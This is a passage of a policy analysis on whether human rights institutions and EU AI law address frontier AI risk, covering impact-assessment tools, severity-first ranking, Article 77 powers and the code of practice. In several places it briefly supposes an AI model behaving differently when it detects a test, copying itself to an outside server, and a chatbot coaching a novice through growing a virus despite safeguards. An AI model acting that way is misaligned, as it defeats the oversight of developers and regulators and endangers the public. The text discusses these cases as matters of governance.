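A general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, can fall into Category II, "High Risk and low stakes". The notes to question 5 exclude AI for casual everyday tasks and give "digital assistants" as an example, so a developer could answer no. Question 9 is about influencing people's behaviour on a large scale, and its notes name chatbots, so the developer would answer yes. Those two answers put the chatbot in Category II, where the advice is to watch for changes in the system or its use and to reassess it once a year.

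The assessment was probably written with simpler assistants in mind, such as those that set timers and read out the weather. A stricter developer would answer yes to question 5, because a chatbot gives people information that may influence their decisions. But the later questions are about whether the system treats people differently on grounds such as age or race. A model that would help anybody grow a virus treats every group alike, so it would fall into Category III, "High Risk and no differential treatment". The measures recommended for that category include more testing for bias, better data and consultation. A system can be placed in Category V or VI only if it treats people unequally, regardless of how many people it might kill.

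The tool does not address frontier risk, but this is hardly a failure, because it is designed to find discrimination and to be combined with other assessments. Some of its procedures would suit frontier models well. It applies to developers as well as to organisations that buy AI, and the first assessment takes place while the idea is still developing. It singles out large language models as needing repeated monitoring. It also covers whether the organisation protects whistleblowers and whether it has tried red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The tool recommends red-teaming only for bias, but AI developers use the same method to look for dangerous abilities.

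### Severity before likelihood

The Danish guidance follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard for companies since 2011. As Kernell and Veiberg explain, severity under the Principles depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (whether anyone can restore those people to a situation at least as good as before). One of these alone can be enough to make a harm severe.

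A company has to address every human rights harm it is involved in. If it cannot address them all at once, it starts with the most severe. It considers likelihood second, when it faces several severe potential harms and cannot deal with them simultaneously.

Companies also may not offset a harm with benefits elsewhere. A developer could not excuse a small chance of catastrophe by pointing to the medicines its model had helped discover.

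Kernell and Veiberg suggest grading each component of severity from A to C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 20% of the population in the area, or over 50% of an identifiable group | Over 10% of the population, or 10–50% of a group | Over 5% of the population, or under 10% of a group |
| Scale | May cause death or serious damage to health | Affects basic necessities such as education and livelihood, or important public services | Anything else |
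| Irremediability | Difficult or impossible to remedy | Possible but not easy | Easy |

There is no formula for combining the grades, so the assessor has to judge. In one example, an algorithm that helps judges decide on sentences gets B for scope, A for scale and B for irremediability. The conclusion is that the harm might be highly severe, partly because it falls mainly on indigenous people.

The grades for scope work poorly for catastrophes because they depend on the share of a population affected. An attack that killed 100,000 people in a city of 400,000 would get an A. The same number of deaths spread across Australia would be about 0.4 per cent of the population, below even the threshold for a C. Kernell and Veiberg adapted the grades from earlier work that was not about digital products, and grading by share of the local population suits a factory better than a model that people can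 use anywhere. They warn assessors to look beyond the totals, but mainly to notice when a small number of victims all belong to the same minority.

Their guidance on likelihood fits frontier risk better. It draws on a UN human rights project on technology companies, and its factors include whether users have the motive and skill to misuse a product. Advanced models could supply the missing skill, so an assessor who took this factor seriously would consider catastrophic misuse fairly early.

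UN experts have not applied the severity test to the most capable models in much detail. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Human Rights Council's working group on business and human rights, explains how the Guiding Principles apply to organisations that buy and use AI. It focuses mainly on "narrow AI", as the Australian Commission did in 2021. It does not directly cover development, but it says that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life.

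### South Korea's two sets of guidelines

South Korea's commission covered impact assessment in its 2022 guidelines and later produced its own assessment tool, but it cannot require anyone to use it. Unlike the commission's tool, the science ministry's separate guidelines have a basis in statute. The ministry issued them under Article 35 of the AI Basic Act on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026).

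The executive director of a Korean digital rights institute criticised this arrangement in an interview with 김 (2026), in *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* (The Rights of "Affected Persons"). The director argued that an effective assessment needs the democratic participation of affected people, such as a patient whose cancer diagnosis involves AI or a job applicant whom AI assesses. The director also said the commission has to be involved because the ministry looks at AI from industry's point of view.

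In both examples, somebody has used AI on an identifiable person. The victims of an AI-assisted attack might never have had contact with the model, and nobody can invite them to a consultation beforehand. The proxies that Kernell and Veiberg recommend could partly solve this. For example, public health officials could speak for people whom an epidemic would endanger.

### Two risks ranked in four ways

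An example with invented figures shows how much the method matters. One company's hiring software wrongly rejects 2,000 people every year. Another company's general-purpose model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping somebody carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. That averages 10 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die.

Many organisations rate risks on a grid, scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores. The hiring software might get 5 for likelihood and 3 for severity, which gives 15. The model would get 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, which gives 5, so it would rank far below the hiring software.

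This result comes mostly from rounding. An attack that kills 100,000 people can't score more than 5 for severity, and an accident that kills 50 might get the same score. If the lowest likelihood score covers everything rarer than once in a century, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the attack each year gets the same score as a 1 in 200 chance, which would mean an average of 500 deaths a year. Multiplying the actual likelihoods by the number of people affected gives 2,000 wrongful rejections a year against an average of 10 deaths. On that basis, the model is the greater concern for anyone who thinks a death is worse than 200 wrongful rejections, as most people probably do.

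Suppose that 40,000 people apply for jobs, 4,000 of them over 55, and the software wrongly rejects 1,200 of the older applicants. That is 30 per cent of them, which is a B for scope under the Danish grades. Losing a chance of a livelihood is a B for scale. The employer could reconsider the applications and pay compensation, so irremediability is perhaps also a B. The attack gets an A for both scale and irremediability, whatever its grade for scope. The model therefore takes priority, but the employer still has to fix its software.

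Under Ontario's tool, the hiring software falls into Category VI because it disadvantages older people without justification. If it had wrongly rejected 2,000 people at random, it would have reached only Category III. The model falls into Category II or III, and the assessor never lists the attack.

| Method | Hiring software | General-purpose model | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-times-severity grid | 5 × 3 = 15 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Hiring software |
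| Multiplying the actual numbers | 2,000 wrongful rejections a year | 10 deaths a year on average | Model, if a death is worse than 200 rejections |
| Severity first | B, B and B | A for scale and irremediability | Model |
| Ontario's tool | Category VI | Category II or III, attack not listed | Hiring software |

A single company would rarely have to choose between these two risks, but an NHRI has to compare very different harms when it decides what to investigate next. If its staff use a grid to compare them, they will keep choosing the hiring software. The severity rule would correct this, but only for risks that somebody has already identified.

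### Assessments under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers. The deployer must describe how it will use the system in line with its intended purpose, for how long and how often. It must also identify the people and groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, and explain who will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong. The European Commission's AI Office must write a template questionnaire for the assessment.

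In April 2025, ENNHRI sent the European Commission ten recommendations on these assessments. Many of its members already had a role under the Act, so they had a direct interest in the quality of the forms. The network recommended that the Commission should:

1. consult the public, including NHRIs, on the template;
2. publish fuller guidance, with examples of how AI can interfere with different rights;
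3. require expertise in fundamental rights, so that organisations do not simply pass the task to their data protection officers;
4. make prevention the main purpose, starting with whether the organisation needs AI at all;
5. base the method on human rights standards and case law;
6. keep the assessments consistent with other rules, including the UN Guiding Principles;
7. require transparency, so that people can challenge decisions and obtain a remedy;
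8. recommend that assessments cover harm to groups and to society as a whole;
9. involve affected people throughout;
10. treat the assessment as a continuing process over the system's whole life.

The most useful passage for frontier risk is a footnote to the fifth recommendation, where ENNHRI explains that severity should matter more than likelihood and that "a very severe risk with low likelihood should still be prioritised for action". A developer following this rule would have to treat even a small chance of a mass-casualty attack as a high priority, though ENNHRI does not draw that conclusion or mention such an attack.

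ENNHRI came close to addressing frontier risk again in its eighth recommendation, where it cited the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which legislators wrote for the most capable general-purpose models. But ENNHRI used the definition to argue that deployers should consider democracy and the environment, and gave the example of social media algorithms that promote extreme views. Like France's CNCDH, the network discussed systemic risk but not the dangers of those models. The paper therefore does not address frontier risk, although it contains the best rule for dealing with it.

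Even if the European Commission adopted all ten recommendations, the assessments would probably miss the risk, because each deployer would assess only its own small share of it. If 10,000 deployers used the model in the example and shared the danger equally, each would record a 1 in 100 million chance per year of contributing to an attack, or an average of 0.001 deaths per year. Any reasonable deployer would rank that below its other risks.

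Kernell and Veiberg discuss a similar problem, which they call cumulative impacts, where companies may not feel responsible for a harm because each contributes so little to it. They recommend that companies share findings and coordinate responses. That could work for privacy, where many companies each collect some of a person's data. It would help less with a dangerous model, because the law firm's contract summaries do not really make an attack more likely. Only the developer can assess the model's abilities as a whole, and the AI Act sets out developers' duties for systemic risk outside Article 27.

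### Admitting a general-purpose model

An assessment form that could deal with general-purpose models would start with what the system can do, then cover what it is for. The developer would have to consider what a skilled, malicious person could do with the model, and what the model itself might do if its operators lost track of it. Human rights guidance already includes part of this. The Council of Europe lists protection against unintended uses among the factors to examine. Kernell and Veiberg hold developers partly responsible for misuse they should have foreseen, and give the example of a company whose data-collection software ends up helping a government spy on its opponents.

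The developer would also have to complete the form before release, and preferably before training. The Ontario tool already applies at the design stage, and the OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI covers companies that develop AI as well as those that use it. Timing matters more for these models than for hiring software. An employer can switch off a biased program and review the applications it rejected, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall downloaded copies, so an annual review could come too late.

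The scoring would need smaller changes. The Ontario bodies could add a question on whether the system could contribute to many deaths. A yes would put the system directly in the highest category, even if the danger is the same for everyone. The Danish Institute could add absolute numbers to its percentages, so that 100,000 deaths would get an A in a country of any size.

Someone with technical expertise would have to check the answers. The Ontario questionnaire already includes a question on whether an independent third party carried out the audit. For a frontier model, that third party could be an AI safety institute.

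A longer form takes more work to complete, and a dental practice that uses a chatbot should not have to answer questions about biological weapons. Limiting the extra questions to developers of the largest models, as South Korea and the EU do with some of their safety duties, would avoid most of this burden. But human rights bodies would then be designing forms for a few dozen companies at most, nearly all of them outside their own countries.

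### Estimating very small probabilities

A sceptic could object that nobody can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance, because no attack like the one in the example has happened and there is no record to calculate a rate from. At 1 in a million, the model would cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year, and at 1 in 100 it would cause 1,000. An assessor could therefore get almost any ranking by changing the probability, and a developer assessing its own product has a reason to choose a low one.

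This is a serious problem for any method that multiplies likelihood by severity. It matters less if assessors rank harms by severity first, since they don't need a precise probability to put the attack near the top. But ranking by severity with no minimum likelihood creates another problem, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any product. Terrorists could plan an attack with a spreadsheet, for example. If a bare possibility were enough, almost every assessment would begin with mass death, and assessors would take a long time to reach the bookkeeper's complaint.

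A sensible lower limit would require a plausible account of how the harm could happen and some evidence for it. Kernell and Veiberg's guidance includes a method of this kind, called futures thinking, from Dunstan Allison-Hope of the consultancy BSR. Assessors start with a plausible development, work out its direct and indirect effects, compare them with a list of human rights, and look for ways to prevent the harm. His example is a driverless car that recognises a wanted person and traps them inside until the police arrive. Assessors could just as easily start with an AI model that reliably helps novices with laboratory work. They would not have to quantify anything, although Allison-Hope presents the method as a supplement to an impact assessment.

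Assessors can also break a small probability into larger ones. In the illustrative case, there might be a 1 in 20 chance that someone with the means attempts an attack in a given year, a 1 in 50 chance that the model makes the crucial difference, and a 1 in 10 chance that the attack then succeeds on this scale. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000. All three are guesses, but testers can gather evidence on the second by comparing how well novices do harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. If a new version raised that figure from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5, the overall risk would be ten times higher. The assessor might not trust the total, but would still have good reason to ask for stronger safeguards.

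Loss of control is harder to break down in this way, because fewer of the steps can be measured and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission address a similar difficulty in their tool by advising any organisation that cannot find out whether its high-risk system discriminates to consider acting as if it does. The same rule would be extremely demanding for loss of control, because a developer would have to consider not releasing a model if it could not show that the model would stay under control.

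## The powers national institutions hold under European AI law

An impact assessment depends on the developer's own answers, and most human rights institutions have no right to see the evidence behind them. Some in the EU now have that right under Article 77 of the AI Act, which lets national authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about AI systems and ask for tests. But the Act makes the European Commission the only supervisor of general-purpose models, so this power barely applies to the models that could cause a catastrophe. The European networks of these institutions recognized part of this problem in 2023 and asked for access to the Commission's files, although they were concerned about discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

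### How the Act divides supervision

Most duties in the AI Act concern high-risk AI systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. The rest are for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing or handling emergency calls. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are lawful, supervise most high-risk systems.

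For general-purpose models, Article 88 gives the European Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the rules, and the Commission acts through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with *systemic risk*. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models.

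The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the South Korean threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

The AI Office can demand the developer's documents, get access to the model and its source code, and evaluate the model with help from independent experts. The Commission can ask the developer to reduce the danger, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The human rights commissions of Australia, Britain and South Korea have no comparable powers.

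Frontier risk easily fits the definition of systemic risk. Risks to human rights fit it too, because legislators listed fundamental rights among the interests at stake. However, legislators gave human rights bodies no formal part in enforcing the rules on models.

### Article 77 before and after the 2026 amendment

Article 77 originally let designated authorities obtain documentation on the high-risk systems in Annex III. It did not specify whom they had to ask, and the institutions understood this to mean they could ask the company directly.

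*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules on access to documentation on 27 July 2026. A designated authority may now "request and access any information or documentation created or maintained" under the AI Act if it needs the material for its mandate. It must send the request to the relevant market surveillance authority, which must provide the material without undue delay and get it from the company first if necessary.

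The amendment also widened the power by removing the reference to high-risk systems in Annex III. An institution can now ask about other AI systems, possibly including a general chatbot.

The rule on testing did not change. If the documents do not show whether someone has breached EU law on fundamental rights, the institution can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests with the institution's "close involvement", but only for a high-risk system. The institution must respect confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets and national security, so it may be unable to publish what it learns.

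Article 77 has applied since 2 August 2026, but institutions can't yet request much. Legislators postponed the duties on high-risk systems that were due to start the same day, including technical documentation and the impact assessments under Article 27. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

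Developers of new general-purpose models, by contrast, have had to document them since 2 August 2025. As of December 2026, the most useful safety documents the Act requires therefore cover the models over which human rights institutions have the least power.

### A chatbot that helps somebody grow a virus

The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) is one of nine Irish bodies with Article 77 powers. Suppose a virologist shows IHREC's staff that an American company's chatbot keeps correcting a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus, despite the company's safeguards. The company built both the chatbot and the model behind it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to life, so IHREC has a reason to look into it.

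The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission could start by writing to the company. Several leading American developers have offices in Dublin, so distance would be less of an obstacle. Article 77 now gives institutions only an indirect route to information, but the European Union confirmed in the preamble to the amendment that they keep any power they have under other laws to demand it directly.

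It is unclear who would have to answer an Article 77 request in this case. When one company makes both a model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone supervises that system, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. According to the preamble, the AI Office then has "the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority", so IHREC could argue that the AI Office must hand over the documents. The AI Office could reply that the Act defines a market surveillance authority as a national body and that Article 77 does not mention the AI Office. Even if IHREC won that argument, it might receive only documents about the chatbot, because the developer's tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons come under the separate rules on models.

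IHREC could not request tests, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

IHREC, like any person or organisation, may complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, and the AI Office can act on complaints about the systems it supervises. But the duty to reduce systemic risk applies to the developer of the model, and the Act expressly gives the right to complain about that developer only to downstream providers, which are companies that build products on the model. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. IHREC would have to write to the AI Office without any special status, or persuade the scientists or an Irish market surveillance authority to take up the case.

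At that point IHREC would hand over the case. The AI Office could test the model and the Commission could seek its withdrawal, which is far more than IHREC could achieve alone. But IHREC would have no right to take part or to learn the result. It is sensible to leave the tests to engineers, but deciding how much danger the public should accept is partly a question about rights, and the Act does not require the AI Office to consult a human rights body about it.

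A case about loss of control could fail earlier. If the model tried to copy itself to an outside server during a laboratory test before its release, the Act might not apply, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Once the model was released in the EU, the developer would probably have to treat the test result as evidence of a systemic risk.

IHREC could do much more if an Irish company used the same model to build software that ranks emergency calls, and the software put callers with strokes at the back of the queue. Ranking emergency calls is a high-risk use under Annex III. Once the postponed duties apply, IHREC could get the company's documents through the Irish market surveillance authority and request tests. If the authority could not finish its investigation without information about the underlying model, it could ask the AI Office,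 and the Office would have 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant.

| | Emergency call software | The general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | IHREC can request them from the Irish market surveillance authority | IHREC has no clear right to them |
| Tests | IHREC can ask the Irish authority to organise them | The AI Office decides whether to evaluate the model |
| Complaint | Anyone can complain to the Irish authority | Only downstream providers have an express right |
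| Withdrawal | The Irish authority can order it | The Commission can request it and fine a developer that refuses |
| Involvement of IHREC | The Irish authority must cooperate with it when it finds a risk to fundamental rights | The Act does not require any |

Companies must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including deaths and breaches of fundamental rights law. Under Article 73, the market surveillance authority must tell the Article 77 bodies, which include IHREC, about reported breaches of fundamental rights law, but not about every death, so IHREC might not hear about callers who died.

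### Designated authorities and their resources

Member states had until 2 November 2024 to name their Article 77 authorities. By 2 May 2025, 25 of the 27 had named a total of 210, according to the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025), which questioned whether such a high number reflected reality. The other two, Italy and Hungary, had missed the deadline (Kroet, 2025).

Most of the 210 listed bodies cannot be NHRIs or equality bodies. ENNHRI's members have a role under the Act in only 15 EU states, and Equinet has 47 members across Europe. Even if every Equinet member were listed and none was also an NHRI, the two groups would make up less than a third of the total. There does not appear to be a published count of the equality bodies alone.

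The national lists vary widely. Greece named four authorities, according to Homo Digitalis' *List of national authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024). Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reports that Cyprus chose its data protection commissioner and its commissioner for administration and human rights. Austria's list, in Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, includes the Ombudsman Board, the data protection authority and bodies that supervise the media and elections. Portugal's *List of entities overseeing the protection of fundamental rights under Article 77* (2025) begins with the communications regulator.

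This spread has some advantages, since a media regulator may understand recommendation algorithms better than an ombudsman does. But none of the nine bodies is obviously responsible for a danger to everybody's life. IHREC warned of this problem in its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Irish government about draft EU guidance on Article 77. IHREC said that bodies with overlapping mandates might duplicate each other's requests or fail to act, and proposed a single national gateway for them.

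Article 77 provides no funding for the bodies it empowers. In the 2026 amendment, legislators promised the AI Office adequate resources and called for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. They made no similar promise to the Article 77 bodies, although several of ENNHRI's members with a role under the Act already lack resources. Equality bodies are better protected because two 2024 EU directives require states to fund them adequately. IHREC wanted the guidance to acknowledge that designation creates new work, which states must fund. It also asked for versions of technical documents that human rights lawyers can understand, since the documents are otherwise of little use to them.

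Some market surveillance authorities are not ready either. Member states had to designate them by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, but legislators cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. An institution may therefore have to send its requests through a newly established authority.

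### What the networks asked for in 2023

ENNHRI adopted a common position on the AI Act in 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the law. ENNHRI welcomed the Act as "an ambitious piece of legislation" and recommended ways to improve its protection of fundamental rights.

Late that year, ENNHRI and Equinet, which together represented more than 60 national bodies, made seven demands in a joint statement to the negotiators. The fourth was about foundation models, a term negotiators then used for large general-purpose models. The networks welcomed independent vetting and risk reduction for the most powerful models, but they wanted the same duties to apply to all foundation models and general-purpose systems. They also wanted the independent testers to have expertise in equality and fundamental rights.

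The statement's other requests would have solved most of IHREC's problems in the virus case. The networks asked for access to the AI Office's technical documentation on general-purpose models, similar to the access national bodies would have for high-risk systems. They wanted the AI Office to notify and cooperate with them whenever it identified a risk to fundamental rights, and they asked for the right to complain to it in their own name "and without any identifiable victims". With these powers, IHREC could have obtained the developer's safety tests and submitted a formal complaint before anyone released a virus.

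The networks justified strict regulation by the "proven systemic harm of these systems on equality and fundamental rights". They wanted to be able to file complaints without an identified victim, because people often do not know that an algorithm has discriminated against them. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although governments meeting at Bletchley that autumn had warned of catastrophic harm. The statement is therefore classified as silent on frontier risk, on the scale used for other documents, though it makes detailed recommendations on general-purpose models.

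Vetting every model might also have had mixed effects on frontier risk. It would have covered smaller models that could still help an attacker, but the AI Office would have had to divide its attention among far more products.

Legislators adopted little of this. The networks had asked for Article 77 institutions to have these powers, but governments and the European Parliament did not grant them.

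### Fundamental rights in the code of practice

The detailed rules on systemic risk are in a code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must assess four risks in every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber abilities; and harmful manipulation.

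The code's requirements on fundamental rights are weaker. Developers have to consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide which ones qualify. The first draft, in November 2024, also named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the drafters later dropped it from the main list. Developers now judge whether discrimination, the main concern of human rights and equality bodies, is a systemic risk, but they must still assess the dangers those bodies seldom discuss.

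Nearly 1,000 people took part in the drafting, many of them from civil society. It is unclear whether ENNHRI or Equinet contributed. The drafting was an obvious opportunity for them to repeat their demand for testers with expertise in fundamental rights, and to ask how developers should weigh a small chance of many deaths.

Companies sign the code voluntarily, and most leading Western developers did so in 2025, though Meta refused. The European Union noted in the 2026 amendment that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company has complied with the law. If the Commission considers a code adequate, developers can still use it to help show that they have met their obligations.

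### The campaign over the 2026 amendment

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, human rights bodies concentrated on keeping their direct access to companies. IHREC warned that market surveillance authorities would become gatekeepers that could delay requests or filter information. It asked for early referrals, maximum response times and "immediate notification for serious or irreversible risks". IHREC was writing about high-risk systems, though immediate notification would also suit a model that helps people grow viruses. IHREC's examples of missing evidence included the origin of training data and error rates for people with different protected characteristics.

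In a joint statement on 12 March 2026, Equinet and ENNHRI argued that the new procedure could conflict with equality bodies' fact-finding rights and with the Paris Principles. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights sent the statement to the Dutch Senate the next day with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). In April, civil society groups complained in EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026) that all three EU institutions wanted to weaken the oversight powers of fundamental rights bodies.

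The institutions won some concessions. Legislators kept the new procedure but required market surveillance authorities to respond without undue delay. They also confirmed that the institutions keep their independence and existing powers, and they kept a shorter version of a public registration duty that the Commission had wanted to abolish. Legislators rejected the networks' position on the dates for high-risk systems.

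None of the networks' eight recommendations was about general-purpose models, even though the same proposal gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of chatbots and other systems that a company builds on its own model. The networks could also have recommended that Article 77 name the AI Office as a body that must answer requests, which could have settled the main uncertainty in the virus case. They had asked for much the same thing in 2023, so they understood the issue. They may have decided to focus their limited influence on powers they were about to lose.

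The amendment also adds a ban that could be a model for rules on frontier risk. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer an AI system in the EU that foreseeably produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards. The ban can apply to a general-purpose image generator even if its developer never intended that use. Legislators could write a similar rule about instructions for biological weapons, although people can recognise a forbidden image much more easily than dangerous laboratory advice.

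### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation that set up the European Court of Human Rights, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join must identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking account of how severe and likely those risks are. The treaty has no separate rules for general-purpose models and does not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control, but a government could still treat either as a risk to the right to life.

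The treaty's obligations are firmest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's main obligations or take other suitable measures. The treaty goes further than the AI Act in one respect on testing, because states may exempt research on systems not yet available for use only if the tests could not interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which a model might escape to outside servers would arguably not qualify for the exemption.

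The networks ENNHRI and Equinet tried to influence the chapter on oversight while negotiators were drafting it. Their *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* called for national supervisors that could investigate, handle complaints, impose penalties and see all necessary information, including source code. The networks wanted states to be able to choose NHRIs and equality bodies for this role, and wanted other supervisors to consult these bodies when they found a risk to human rights.

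The final treaty is weaker. It requires states to have at least one independent and effective oversight mechanism with the necessary powers, expertise and resources, but does not specify a power to impose penalties. If the oversight mechanism is a new body, the state must help it cooperate with existing human rights institutions "where practicable".

The networks did not discuss general-purpose models or national security in their statement, but this is weak evidence of their priorities because they were commenting on a single chapter. The treaty's scope limits what any supervisor can do. A state need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether. The AI Act likewise exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national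 security purposes.

These exemptions matter more for frontier risk than for hiring software, because governments often treat biological and cyber threats as security matters. If an intelligence service used a model to find ways to disable hospital computers, the government might refuse to show the results to a human rights institution. The British and Australian commissions already face similar restrictions on inquiries into their countries' intelligence agencies.

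## The global alliance of institutions and the UN human rights office

ENNHRI and Equinet represent only European bodies. Worldwide, NHRIs belong to GANHRI, the alliance that accredits them, and in spring 2026 its members drew up a common position on digital technology. Five months later Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned governments that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. His office, OHCHR, is the secretariat for accreditation and co-hosted the spring meeting, so the large difference between the two positions is not due to a lack of contact.

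### GANHRI's statement of April 2026

More than 300 people from NHRIs, UN bodies and civil society attended the annual meeting in Geneva from 30 March to 1 April, according to GANHRI (2026). The last day's conference was on human rights in the digital space, and a 41-paragraph outcome statement contains the institutions' conclusions (GANHRI, 2026). Timor-Leste's institution published a copy headed "Draft", so the final wording may differ.

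The institutions were most worried about what governments and platforms do to people with digital tools. They listed unlawful surveillance, misuse of personal data, discriminatory profiling, online harassment and the manipulation of information. They wanted governments to stop shutting down the internet during elections and protests, and to keep offline versions of public services for people who cannot use a computer. They observed that digitalisation often moved faster than laws and oversight, so harmful practices could become normal before anyone properly understood them.

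Nine of the 41 paragraphs mention AI by name. Paragraph 16 has the most detail and covers public authorities that use AI in areas such as policing, migration and healthcare. The institutions asked for clear laws, safeguards before use, human oversight and independent scrutiny, and said people must be able to understand a decision, contest it and get redress. In paragraph 18 they called for mandatory human rights impact assessments, but only for technology that public authorities use. A private laboratory would not have to assess a new model, and a ministry that later bought access to it would probably assess only its own use.

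Only paragraph 17 connects AI with danger to life. It concerns AI and neurotechnology in "military and security management contexts", including autonomous technology, and calls for rigorous safeguards and respect for the laws of war. It would cover a drone that picks its own targets, but not a civilian chatbot that helps somebody grow a virus.

Paragraph 25 has the widest reach, because it covers private developers of AI as well as the organisations that use it. The institutions said these companies should follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, find and address the harm they cause, and "regularly assess high-risk AI systems". Those principles put the most severe harms first, so a developer who applied paragraph 25 conscientiously would soon consider the risk of mass-casualty attacks. But the institutions did not draw that conclusion themselves. Their statement does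 not mention general-purpose models, catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so it counts as silent on frontier risk.

The silence is weaker evidence than the Australian Commission's reply on general-purpose models, because the conference was about digital life as a whole and the obvious subjects were surveillance and censorship. But the institutions also wrote about less obvious subjects, such as the water that AI data centres consume and the use of brain technology in armies. The gravest risks of AI were also in the news. Five days earlier, The Elders (2026), a group of former heads of government and other senior figures, had published a declaration with AI leaders and Nobel laureates, who warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and its governance "is becoming a crisis".

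### Writing in the name of every institution

GANHRI surveyed its members before the conference and used the results to plan the discussion. Members would have raised the subjects they already worked on, most of which had come to them through complaints they received and national scandals.

The statement begins "we, the National Human Rights Institutions", so the text had to be acceptable both to research institutes in Scandinavia and to ombudsmen whose governments harass them. It relies on long lists and loose promises, as such texts usually do. The rights at stake are "including but not limited to" a string of examples, and the institutions promise to act according to their "respective mandates, priorities, capacities, and national contexts", which commits no particular institution to anything.

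Some entries in the lists look like contributions from particular regions. For example, "very large online platforms" is a term from EU law, and stateless communities and internet shutdowns matter far more in some countries than in others. In this kind of drafting, a member can often get a sentence added if nobody objects, and a few determined opponents can get one removed. The other members would have given up little by accepting a sentence about models that help people make weapons. The most likely explanation for its absence is that nobody proposed it, although a cautious member might have objected to endorsing a claim about a risk that its own staff could not assess.

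### A toolkit for institutions that are still going digital

Another publication from the same spring suggests that many members were still moving from paper to computers. GANHRI, OHCHR and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) produced a Digital Readiness Toolkit. Norway funded it, and the institutions of Honduras, Malawi, Nepal, Nigeria, Oman, Palestine and Uruguay advised on it. Institutions use the toolkit to rate their progress on a five-level scale from "Manual/Analog" to "Mature", according to CADE's *UNDP and GANHRI launch Digital Readiness Toolkit for national human rights institutions* (2026).

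Pakistan's commission, one of the two case studies, resumed work in November 2021 with little equipment. Its staff started with basic repairs and email before they built a system to manage a backlog of more than 10,000 complaints. Nigeria's commission moved complaint registration online during the 2020 lockdowns and reported more than two million complaints in 2024.

The toolkit treats AI as something an institution might use. Software could sort documents or find patterns in complaints, and staff would need to watch for bias and protect the data of victims and witnesses. The toolkit also includes AI in one of its ten categories of risk from going digital. This advice is useful for a commission that still relies on paper files. It doesn't cover engineered pandemics, which are outside the scope of a manual on office systems.

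The toolkit makes it easier to understand why the April statement does not address frontier risk. A commission that has only recently set up email has more urgent work than reading an AI laboratory's safety tests. But GANHRI also includes the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which has published detailed guidance on assessing digital products, and the Australian Commission, which has written about AI for years. A few such members could have drafted a paragraph on frontier risk for the whole alliance.

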